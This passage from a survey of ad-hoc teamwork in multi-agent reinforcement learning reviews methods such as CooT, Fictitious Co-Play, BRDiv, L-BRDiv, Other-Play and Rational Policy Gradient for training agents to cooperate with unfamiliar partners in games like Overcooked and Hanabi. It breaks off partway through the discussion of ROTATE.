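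The POAM algorithm trains an encoder that turns an agent's own observations and actions into an embedding of the rest of the team. Two decoder networks are trained to predict every other team member's current observations and actions from this embedding, which forces the encoder to retain information about those teammates. The decoders' targets are available only during training, but the encoder needs only the agent's own history, so it also works with unfamiliar teammates after training.

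The unfamiliar teammates were trained with five different learning algorithms. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues confirmed that teams trained with different algorithms, and even separate teams trained with the same one, had learned incompatible conventions. In simple particle-world tasks and the combat game StarCraft II, POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the alternatives. It also did better than methods without an agent model when its teammates were unlike those in training. The mix of teammates changed between episodes but not during them, so these experiments don't show how quickly POAM would notice that a teammate had been replaced mid-task.

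Embeddings are hard to interpret and usually tied to one task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a list of yes-or-no capabilities for the partner. A person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may prefer not to. The robot should rule out plans that depend on the person lifting it only if they are unable to. The agent samples possible lists of capabilities, simulates how it and its partner would have done the last task under each, and favours the lists that best match what happened. It can use the estimate in other tasks, and in simulation it also adapted when capabilities changed over time.

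People were harder to model. In 225 recorded Overcooked runs by 15 participants, behaviour often differed considerably from the single plan the simulation produced. Comparing each run with a varied set of plans substantially improved the estimates.

### Adapting in context

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to agents. The input contains a record of recent episodes, and during training the network learns to use this record to choose actions that suit its partner. If the partner changes, the record should change too, and so should the agent's behaviour.

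In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, the Coordination Transformer. They gave partners event-based preferences, as *ZSC-Eval* does, and trained a best response to each. They then trained the transformer on data from 36 of these best responses to predict the action that the best response would take, given up to five earlier episodes with the same partner. For testing, they selected 10 or 15 partners per kitchen, and the agent played 50 consecutive episodes with each, starting with no earlier episodes on record.

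Across five Overcooked kitchens, CooT averaged a return of 68.8 and a BR-Prox of 0.57. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains one policy with the same population of partners, averaged 56.2 and 0.44. CooT's advantage was largest where the agents had to coordinate closely. In a circular kitchen with several recipes, it scored 46.0 and the next best method scored 30.2. CooT was slightly behind Hidden-Utility Self-Play in the ordinary Coordination Ring and in Asymmetric Advantages. Its returns rose over the first 15 episodes and then held steady. PACE averaged 36.0 in the same experiments, below an agent that simply imitated the best responses.

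In a study where 36 people played in Coordination Ring, CooT again had the highest mean return, 63.5 to the runner-up's 53.0, and half the participants named it their favourite. They rated its ability to adapt only slightly higher than the runner-up's, at 3.1 to 2.9, so adaptation may explain only part of its lead with people.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues also swapped partners without warning in Coordination Ring. They used three partners, one that avoided standing still, one that liked it and one that avoided picking up dishes, and tested all six possible swaps. CooT took between one and six episodes, 3.67 on average, to earn its normal reward with the new partner. Its record holds five episodes, so after five with the new partner it contains nothing from the old one. The slower recoveries may therefore reflect the record filling up with new episodes more than any recognition of a change,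 but this cannot explain the quicker ones, some of which took only one or two episodes. Records longer than five episodes lowered performance, which the paper attributes to outdated information. Choosing the length of the record thus involves much the same compromise as choosing the assumed chance of a switch, because a longer record provides more evidence about a stable partner but retains episodes with a previous partner for longer.

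A much harsher test produced the opposite result. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OvercookedV2, in which agents see only a small area around them, recipes change after each delivery and agents lose points for wrong deliveries. The agents learned from records of play with 80 partners that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners instead followed hand-written rules and fell into four families, from H1, which contributes very little on its own, to H4, which can do the whole job alone. Each partner kept the same policy for all 100 episodes, so the benchmark tests whether agents can recognise a partner, not whether they notice when its behaviour changes.

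The benchmark compares two standard in-context methods. Algorithm Distillation learns to continue records of another agent improving from beginner to expert. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based, learns to predict an expert's action. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, trains on the same data to maximise return directly.

| Mean return | Unfamiliar partners | Unfamiliar partners and kitchens |
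|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of the methods clearly beat random actions. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both in-context methods earned 40 with partner H4, but random actions earned 35 to 40, so the partner was doing nearly all the work. With H1 and H2, the two methods usually earned nothing. In one wide kitchen with H1, Algorithm Distillation averaged −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23.4, while random actions earned 0. Jing and colleagues conclude that the agents were actively interfering with their partners.

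Returns also stayed flat over the 100 episodes in almost every case. This is unsurprising with H4, where there was little left to gain. The scores of 0 with H1 are also ambiguous, because the comparison with random actions does not show how much a best response could have earned. The negative scores are clearer evidence that the agents failed to learn, because they could have avoided those scores by doing nothing. Larger networks brought only modest gains. Extending the record from 250 to 2,000 steps made no consistent difference, and even 10,000 steps helped only in some settings. Telling the agents what their partners had done reduced some of the worst losses but lowered returns elsewhere.

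CooT and this benchmark differ in several ways, including how much of the kitchen the agents see. The most important difference is probably that CooT's test partners came from the same generated pool as its training partners, whereas the benchmark's came from a different source. The results suggest that in-context agents can identify a new partner only when it resembles those in the training data, a limitation they share with PLASTIC.

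### Partners who react to the ego agent

In the tests above, partners switch regardless of what the ego agent does. A partner may also change in response to the ego agent's actions, and then even finding out who the partner is can lower the ego agent's payoff. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates this with a game that two players repeat forever. The ego agent has two actions to choose from and its partner has three. The table shows the ego agent's payoff in each round.

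| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 for as long as the ego agent does, but if the ego agent ever plays 2, it plays safe in every later round. Another possible partner does the same with the actions reversed. Both use a grim trigger, a strategy also familiar from repeated social dilemmas. Each partner would cooperate forever with an ego agent that played the matching action from the start, for a payoff of 2 per round. But the ego agent must make its first move before it has learned anything, and a wrong move ends cooperation permanently, so later learning can't help. The best average it can guarantee is 1.5 per round, by choosing its first action with a coin toss and repeating that action.

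Loftin and Oliehoek measure the loss as adaptive regret, which is the long-run average payoff the ego agent would have got by following the best fixed strategy from the first round, minus the average payoff it actually gets. The comparison accounts for how the partner would have behaved differently. In this game, the regret is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

A partner that never forgives may seem an unfair test, though Loftin and Oliehoek point out that an agent could reasonably retreat to a safe strategy when its partner does something unexpected. Their main theorem covers partners who always forgive. They call a partner open-ended if the ego agent can commit to any of its fixed strategies at any time and still earn the same long-run average, whatever mistakes it made earlier. The theorem concerns a game with N actions, at least three, in which the ego agent earns 1 for matching its partner and 0 otherwise.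 For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which

adaptive regret ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions the bound is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs a partner to defeat each type of learning algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled, then rewards only the action it was least likely to choose. The ego agent could still earn 1 per round by switching to that action, but it no longer explores. If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stay with its current action, plays at random for slightly longer, and only then starts to match that action. By then, the ego agent has nearly always switched to another action. The bound above still applies to an algorithm that chooses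 at random between settling and exploring, because one partner can combine the two tactics.

Such a partner must know the ego agent's algorithm in detail, which few real partners do. The theorem rules out a guarantee of success with all forgiving partners, but it does not imply that learning usually fails. For algorithms that may either settle or explore forever, the partner's strategy may also be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with all computable open-ended partners. Even so, the result counts against claims, such as the one made for Fastap, that an agent can adapt to any teammates.

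A guarantee is possible if the partner's reactions settle within a limited time. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if, after some fixed number of rounds, the ego agent can judge a strategy reliably regardless of what happened before. With such a partner, the existing strategic experts algorithm achieves zero adaptive regret in the long run by trying each strategy for long enough. Similar guarantees exist for partners that remember only the ego agent's last k actions. One algorithm works even if the trial period lengthens during the game, provided that it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played.

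These conditions exclude some ordinary partners. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, a player responds to how often the other player has chosen each action since the game began. If the ego agent has played 1 for n rounds, such a partner will not move to 2 until it has seen 2 more than n times, just as the driver's ten lefts took ten rights to cancel. The longer the two have played together, the longer the ego agent must persist with a new strategy before it can tell whether the strategy works. Loftin and Oliehoek, who present the theorem, therefore call finite memory "too restrictive" an assumption. They suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given its beliefs about the ego agent. For example, it would use a complicated strategy only if it expected to do better than with a simple one. They leave finding algorithms with guarantees under that assumption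 to future work.

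## Training with varied populations of partners

PLASTIC and the in-context agents recognise a new partner only if it resembles those in their training data, so the choice of training partners matters a great deal. Researchers usually provide these partners in two stages:

1. Build a set of partner policies, p₁ to pₙ, usually with reinforcement learning.
2. Freeze these policies and train the ego agent e with partners drawn from the set at random, to maximise its average return, (1/n) Σᵢ J(e, pᵢ).

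The ego agent becomes a best response to the whole set. Its partners have stopped learning, so it has to adapt to them. Suppose half the cars in the set keep left and half keep right. Always keeping to one side earns only 0.5 on average, so training with the set rewards the agent for learning to recognise partners, even without a list of types.

### Why partners that learn together converge

Agents can get many training partners by learning together in a population whose members are paired at random. This form of population-based training has worked in competitive team games, but when all members share a reward, they tend to become alike. For example, if 60% of the cars in a population happen to keep left early in training, a car that keeps left safely passes 60% of the cars it meets, while one that keeps right safely passes only 40%. Keeping left therefore earns more reward, so more cars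 learn to do it until they all follow the same convention.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, conclude that training such a population ends up little different from self-play. Hu and colleagues also trained a population in Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

### Fictitious Co-Play: earlier versions as partners

Fictitious Co-Play, a method from Strouse and colleagues, trains 32 partner agents in separate self-play runs that differ only in the random seed, so the agents can settle on different conventions. It saves three versions (checkpoints) of each agent: one before training, one when it earns half its final reward, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners of varying skill from 32 training runs.

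The experiments used five Overcooked kitchens and three kinds of held-out partner: a human proxy, self-play agents from other runs, and untrained agents. The table shows the mean number of soups delivered per episode. In two of the variants, the training partners also differed in network architecture.

| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Without earlier checkpoints | With varied architectures | Varied architectures, no earlier checkpoints |
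|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints more than halved the score with the human proxy, even though the remaining 32 partners still came from separate runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from partners who play badly and create situations that two experts never would. This fits *OvercookedV2*'s finding that most failures in Overcooked come from poor coverage of states. The result with untrained agents is less impressive than it looks, because the ego agent trained with very similar agents.

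In a study with 114 people, each playing 20 one-minute episodes, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 in each case). Participants also preferred it to all three. It used the two pots in a kitchen almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The cloned model was trained on only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the study does not show how the method compares with training on plentiful human data.

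### Rewarding partners for behaving differently

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety of conventions to chance. A game with ten independent choices between two conventions would have 1,024 combinations, and 32 training runs could cover at most about 3% of them. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games may require an unrealistically large population.

Other methods reward variety directly. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives the partners a bonus for population entropy, which measures how unpredictable an action is if it comes from a randomly chosen member of the population. The calculation first averages the policies and then takes the entropy of the average:

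π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a | s) log₂ π̄(a | s)

The entropy is 0 for two cars that both keep left. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. It is also 1 bit if both cars choose a side at random each time, even though neither follows a convention. The bonus therefore rewards variety within each policy as well as differences between policies.

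The Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies:

JSD = H(π̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ)

The divergence is 1 for the two cars with opposite conventions and 0 for the two random ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used this measure to compare populations of eight partners in five Overcooked kitchens. The average was 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for Maximum Entropy Population, and 0.429 for CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to cooperate poorly with the strategies of earlier ones. The entropy bonus thus raised the average only slightly, and it did not prevent near-duplicates. In one kitchen, the two most similar Maximum Entropy partners had a divergence of 0.005, compared with 0.112 for the most similar pair from Fictitious Co-Play.

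TrajeDi, short for Trajectory Diversity, compares whole trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions in an episode. As *JaxAHT* describes it, the method trains a population to earn high returns while also encouraging its members to produce different distributions of trajectories. In outline, it maximises

Σᵢ J(pᵢ, pᵢ) + α × D(p₁, …, pₙ)

where D measures how much the distributions differ and α sets the weight of that difference. This can reveal differences that do not show up in the probabilities of single actions. TrajeDi also trains the ego agent alongside the partners, so the two stages merge into one.

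### Different behaviour, same response

Partners can differ in ways that don't change how the ego agent should respond. Suppose one car keeps left and sounds its horn, a second keeps left silently, and a third keeps right silently. The second car differs from each of the others in one action, so a measure that counts differing actions scores both differences equally. But the ego agent should keep left when it meets either of the first two cars, and keep right only when it meets the third. A population could therefore score well on variety if its cars used their horns in many different patterns but all kept left.

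*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) introduces BRDiv, which looks for partners that need different responses. It trains each partner pₖ together with its own best response, BRₖ, and rewards the partner for doing well with that best response and badly with those of the other partners:

w₁ J(pₖ, BRₖ) − w₂ Σⱼ J(pₖ, BRⱼ), over all j ≠ k

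Jing and colleagues set w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 0.5 when they used BRDiv to generate ten training partners. In the car example, honking no longer helps, because a silent car that keeps left does just as well with the best response to one that honks. However, a partner can also avoid the penalty by sabotaging anyone who is not its own best response.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, propose that training partners should teach an agent the policies in a minimum coverage set. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The ideal training population has at least one partner for each policy in this set, and any further partners would be redundant.

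Their example shows how BRDiv can leave out a necessary partner. Two players each choose one of three actions and share the payoff in the table.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each action is the best response to itself, so the minimum coverage set has three policies. Suppose BRDiv compares two populations of three partners, one playing A, B and C and the other playing A, B and B. The partners' payoffs with their own best responses add up to 22 in both populations. Their payoffs with the best responses to the other partners add up to 16 in the first population, because each of the four mismatched pairings involving C has a payoff of 4, but only 12 in the second. BRDiv therefore scores the second population higher, even though it duplicates B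 and omits C, whatever positive weight it gives to payoffs with the other partners' best responses.

Rahman and colleagues replace the penalty with constraints. Their method, L-BRDiv, maximises Σᵢ J(pᵢ, BRᵢ), provided that for every pair i ≠ j

J(pᵢ, BRⱼ) + τ ≤ J(pᵢ, BRᵢ)

J(pⱼ, BRᵢ) + τ ≤ J(pᵢ, BRᵢ)

where τ is a small positive number. A mismatched pair may now earn a good return, as long as the matched pair earns more. The duplicate B breaks this rule because 6 + τ is greater than 6, but the population with A, B and C satisfies it. L-BRDiv gives every constraint its own weight, which it adjusts during training, so researchers don't have to tune one weight for all of them.

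In this game L-BRDiv found all three policies, while BRDiv and a similar method, LIPO, found two. In a foraging task where agents could collect three objects in six different orders, L-BRDiv found four or five of the six policies, also more than the other methods. Ego agents trained with L-BRDiv's partners earned significantly more with unfamiliar hand-written partners in three of four games. In the fourth, mismatched partners always earned 0, and all the methods found the complete set. BRDiv did slightly better there because some of L-BRDiv's partners took detours, so the ego agent learned to be less decisive. These results strongly support the theory, but the games were small and each method had only four training runs.

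### Partners from a generative model

A fixed set of partners leaves out behaviours that fall between those of its members. GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), tries to cover these with a generative model, a network that learns to produce behaviour similar to recorded play. The ego agent then trains with partners sampled from the model. The model can learn first from simulated agents and then from a small amount of human data. This second step updates either the whole network or only the decoder, which turns a compact code into actions.

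This makes limited human data more useful, because the model does not have to learn the game from people alone. But it still depends on the original data. If every recorded partner keeps left, there is little reason to expect the model to produce one that keeps right.

### Other-Play: removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play needs no population. It discourages the ego agent from relying on choices that another training run could just as well have made differently. Hu and colleagues start from the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the game unchanged. If φ is a symmetry chosen at random, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

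E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling can turn the partner's choice of a lever worth 1 into any of the nine, but it leaves the unique lever worth 0.9 in place. Other-Play therefore selects that lever.

Hanabi's colours can be reordered in 120 ways without changing the game. Other-Play shows each agent its own random reordering during training, so in effect the agent plays with 120 versions of its partner. Adding Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, or from 17.65 to 22.07 when the agents also predicted which cards were playable. Self-play scores barely changed. In games with the board game club, the Other-Play agent lost all three lives 45% of the time, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher with 15 of the 20 decks and tied with two.

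Other-Play requires designers to know the symmetries in advance, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One Other-Play agent still used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. That rule treats all colours alike, so reordering them doesn't affect it. Other-Play also doesn't help two cars that meet only once on the narrow lane, where left and right are perfectly symmetrical and any policy earns 0.5.

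### Cross-Environment Cooperation: varying the task

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary self-play but changes the task in every episode. The agent maximises the average of J(e, e) over many tasks. A habit such as walking to the third cell from the left works in only a few kitchens, so the agent gains more from general rules, such as getting out of its partner's way.

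Cross-Environment Cooperation trains agents in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. Its agents did not train in the five standard kitchens, which were used for testing, while the rival agents trained in those kitchens directly. Cross-Environment Cooperation still achieved higher cross-play scores than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and learns to predict them. In 100 further kitchens new to all the agents, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored 0.

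Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people in the two hardest standard kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. Participants still rated it above E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may score lower than a less accommodating partner because it adapts to people who play poorly.

Changing the task doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The trained agents did well with new goal locations but scored lower with unfamiliar partners. A rule such as "meet at the upper goal" works almost wherever the goals are, so moving them may do little to discourage it.

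### Comparison under one implementation

Most of these results come from the papers that proposed the methods. *JaxAHT* compares the methods more evenly, using the same network design throughout and trying up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task. The tasks were two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. CoMeDi, *ROTATE* and Fictitious Co-Play were among the strongest methods, and each came first on at least one task. TrajeDi was also surprisingly competitive.

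BRDiv and L-BRDiv were not among the top three, even though the test set included partners made with each method. L-BRDiv's advantage in small games therefore did not clearly carry over to larger ones.

Results also depend on how the ego agent learns from the population. *JaxAHT* compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with two methods that explicitly model the partner. The better of the two, MeLIBA, clearly beat PPO in both Overcooked kitchens. All three methods performed about equally in foraging, but both partner-modelling methods did much worse than PPO in the small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* suggests that modelling the partner helps in Overcooked because partners take distinct roles, such as carrying onions or serving soup, and each role requires a very different response.

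### Where the approach breaks down

A training population may not cover every kind of partner an agent will meet. *PopGen* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with partners that do only part of the work. Two of these partners plate and serve soup but never fetch an onion, so the agent being tested has to supply the onions. The paper's own agent put about five onions in the pot per episode. Agents trained with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or Maximum Entropy Population stuck to plating and did little when the partner was already plating. Another partner filled the pot but never served. With that partner, the self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode without ever starting the pot. *PopGen*'s agent also struggled, serving less than one soup per episode.

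Generating the partners can take far more training than learning to cooperate with them. In the *JaxAHT* comparison, the two-stage methods spent 165 million of their 195 million training steps on partners for most tasks. BRDiv trains a best response for every partner and compares all the pairings, so ten partners require ten more policies and 100 pairings. The two-stage methods also did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, while methods that train partners and ego agent together did about equally well on both. If a population is specific to one kitchen, researchers have to train another population for the next kitchen.

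More variety can also make learning harder. When Jha and colleagues combined their changing kitchens with E3T's partly random partners, the mean cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2, and training rewards fell by about half. Jha and colleagues suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar combination work by changing two things. They replaced the random actions with a fixed set of partners, each trained in many kitchens and saved at three levels of skill. They also trained the ego agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task. When the task was included, a simple classifier could identify the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, with increasing accuracy as an episode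 went on.

In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher in two kitchens it had never seen than Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population and CoMeDi agents that had trained in them. It also outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation, and participants rated it the most adaptable. Yet its training partners were the least varied of the four populations that Zhang and colleagues measured, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.299. Its lead therefore probably came more from the changing kitchens and the prediction task than from unusual variety among its partners.

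## Generating difficult partners that still want to cooperate

A population fixed in advance can leave out the partners that an agent handles badly. Adversarial training searches for them. While the ego agent learns, an adversary agent plays as its partner and learns to lower the ego agent's return. The ego agent can then practise on the weaknesses the adversary finds. This works well in zero-sum games, but in cooperative games it tends to produce partners that no agent could work with. Newer methods restrict the adversary so that it can be difficult without making the task impossible.

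### Why an adversary blocks a shared task

In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the ego agent loses. An adversary that keeps the ego agent's return low is therefore playing well, and the ego agent improves by learning to resist it. When the two agents share a reward, the adversary can lower the ego agent's return only by lowering its own, and the easiest way to do this is usually to stop the team from scoring at all.

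Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate this with a game in which the ego agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Action E gives both players −1 whatever the ego agent does. Suppose the other payoffs are as follows:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
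| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimise the ego agent's return always plays E. The ego agent then earns −1 with either action, so it has no reason to change how it plays. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the adversary acts against its own interest in the game in order to hurt the ego agent. An adversary that played D against an ego agent committed to A would be far more useful, because the ego agent could do better by playing B more often.

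Self-sabotage also affects BRDiv and similar methods, known as adversarial diversity, which reward agents for scoring well within a pair and badly across pairs. Lauffer and colleagues show what can go wrong in another shared-reward game:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible pairs are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and the mismatched pairings earn 0. If the first pair switches from C to D, it earns only 0.9, but the mismatched pairing of B with D earns −1. The paper's experiments use a weight of 0.25 on mismatched returns. With that weight, the sensible population scores 1 + 1 − 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 2, and the population with D scores 0.9 + 1 − 0.25 × (0 − 1) = 2.15. The method therefore selects D, although D earns less than C whichever row the other player chooses.

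CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tries to prevent this by hiding from each partner whom it is playing with. It trains partners one at a time. Each new partner must score well with its own best response and badly with the earlier partner it scores highest with. In some episodes, called mixed play, the other player's actions come at random from either the new partner's best response or that earlier partner. The best response then takes over, and the new partner must score well from the current state of the game, so it loses reward if it has already sabotaged the game.

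Lauffer and colleagues object that this can't work in the game above, which lasts one step and gives the players nothing to observe. A partner that plays D there doesn't need to know who it is playing with. They also found sabotage in longer games. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, CoMeDi agents from different pairs stood in front of the plate dispenser so their partner couldn't finish a dish. In a coin-collecting game, the experimenters added a corner square that cost both players 0.1 for every step either stood there. CoMeDi's agents learned to go there when they met a partner from another pair.

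### Requiring a partner to be somebody's best response

The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose is to let the adversary pursue any objective, provided that its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player might have. They call such a partner rational. If O is the adversary's objective, such as a low return for the ego agent, the problem becomes:

maximise O(p, e) over partners p, provided that p is a best response to some policy e′

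The policy e′ can differ from the ego agent's own. In the first game, D is a best response to B, so the adversary may play D even against an ego agent that plays A. It may not play E, which is never a best response. The ego agent's safest policy is to play A and B half the time each, which guarantees it 0.5 with any rational partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing because the policy that hurts the ego agent most is already the best response to it.

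Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to any other policy would be very hard. Rational Policy Gradient avoids this check by giving each adversary its own training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its reward with its manipulator. The manipulator acts so that what the adversary learns will hurt the ego agent. Influencing another agent through its learning is called opponent shaping.

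Suppose the ego agent always keeps left on the narrow lane. The manipulator starts keeping right, so the adversary learns to keep right to pass it, and then blocks the ego agent whenever they meet. The adversary never learns to park across the lane, because it would get no reward for that with the manipulator.

Let θ be the adversary's parameters and M the manipulator's. Each update has five steps:

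1. Copy the adversary's parameters.
2. Train the copy for one or more steps with the manipulator: θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ, M), where the gradient is taken with respect to θ and α is the step size.
3. Pair the updated copy with the ego agent and measure the adversarial objective O(θ′).
4. Adjust M in the direction that raises O(θ′), by differentiating through the learning in step 2.
5. Give the real adversary one ordinary training step with the manipulator.

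The manipulators are needed only during training. The adversary also does a small share of its training, 10% in Overcooked, with the agents it will be tested with. Otherwise, the manipulator could succeed just by keeping the adversary away from the situations that arise with the ego agent, and the adversary would play badly in those situations from inexperience. If the share is too large, the manipulator loses all influence.

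The constraint can still allow sabotage, because the imagined policy e′ may itself be a saboteur. If one cook blocks the only plate dispenser, the other earns nothing whatever it does, so every policy is a best response to the blocker, including blocking. The share of training with the ego agent discourages this because it rewards the adversary for scoring. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of converging to rational partners.

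The constraint may also be too strict in another respect. A beginner who makes mistakes is often not a best response to anyone, so a search confined to rational partners would tend to leave beginners out. Yet partners like this accounted for much of the success of Fictitious Co-Play.

### What the rational adversaries found

In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues compared adversarial diversity with and without their method. Adding Rational Policy Gradient gives the version called AD-RPG.

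| Method | Return within a pair | Return across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Adversarial diversity scored low across pairs because its agents blocked the dispenser, so having the largest gap between the columns is not good evidence that it produces the most varied partners. Lauffer and colleagues conclude from AD-RPG's score that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity.

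However, Cramped Room has at least two conventions that can clash, as the paper's own attack on a self-play agent shows. The agent earned 240 when paired with itself, but only 4.6 with a rational adversary trained against a frozen copy of it. The self-play agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, while the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise, which works just as well with a partner who does the same. AD-RPG's agents probably scored 240 because they had learned to cope with either convention. That is good for their robustness, but it makes the score a poor measure of how many conventions exist.

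The agents also adapted in STORM, the coin game, where two players collect red or green coins on a grid and both earn 1 if they meet and show the same colour. AD-RPG's two pairs each learned to collect a different colour. When agents from different pairs played together, each first collected its usual colour, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin for a partial reward.

To compare attacks, Lauffer and colleagues used a version of STORM in which players can't see where their partner is, which prevents most such adaptation. They trained ego agents in several ways, froze them and attacked each with three kinds of adversary. The first minimised the ego agent's return, and the second did the same under the rationality constraint. The third was also bound by that constraint but maximised the ego agent's regret. To estimate regret, they trained another agent to play well with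 the adversary and compared that agent's return with the ego agent's.

| How the ego agent was trained | Return in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack on return | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational adversary minimising return | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary maximising regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
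| PAIRED (regret, no rationality constraint) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The unrestricted attack does not show which ego agents are more robust, because an adversary can reduce any agent's score to 0 by collecting no coins. Agents trained with unrestricted adversarial diversity, or with an unrestricted adversary that minimised their return, scored 0 in every column.

The self-play agent looks robust under the rational attack on return, but the attack on regret shows that it isn't. A high score may therefore mean only that an attack failed to find the weakness. AD-RPG does hardly better, at 0.25. Its agents cope with clashing conventions by watching their partner, and this version of the game removes much of that information. The regret-trained agent's 0.84 calls for some caution because the agent trained with the same kind of adversary that tested it. The agent trained against a rational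 adversary minimising return did not have this advantage and still scored 0.72.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained five runs of each method in four Overcooked kitchens and two reduced versions of Hanabi, and paired all the resulting agents. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other across a counter, self-play agents trained with two different levels of randomness were completely incompatible. AD-RPG agents in the receiving role could adapt to any way of passing the onions. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, AD-RPG agents earned clearly more reward with one another than self-play agents did. However, all the partners came from the methods being compared, and none were people or models of people.

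The method also needs a lot of compute. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trains twice as many agents, and AD-RPG took about three times as long as adversarial diversity. Differentiating through another agent's learning gives noisy estimates, so training needs large batches.

### ROTATE: difficult but competent partners

ROTATE, by Wang and colleagues, restricts the adversary's competence instead of its rationality. Training alternates between two phases. In the generation phase, the ego agent stays fixed while a new partner and its best response learn from scratch, and the partner tries to maximise the ego agent's cooperative regret. In the update phase, the ego agent trains with partners drawn at random from all those generated so far. The next generation phase then targets the ego agent's remaining weaknesses.

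Regret might seem to rule out hopeless partners by itself, since an ego agent has no regret with a partner nobody could help. It does not rule out poor ones. Wang and colleagues give this example:

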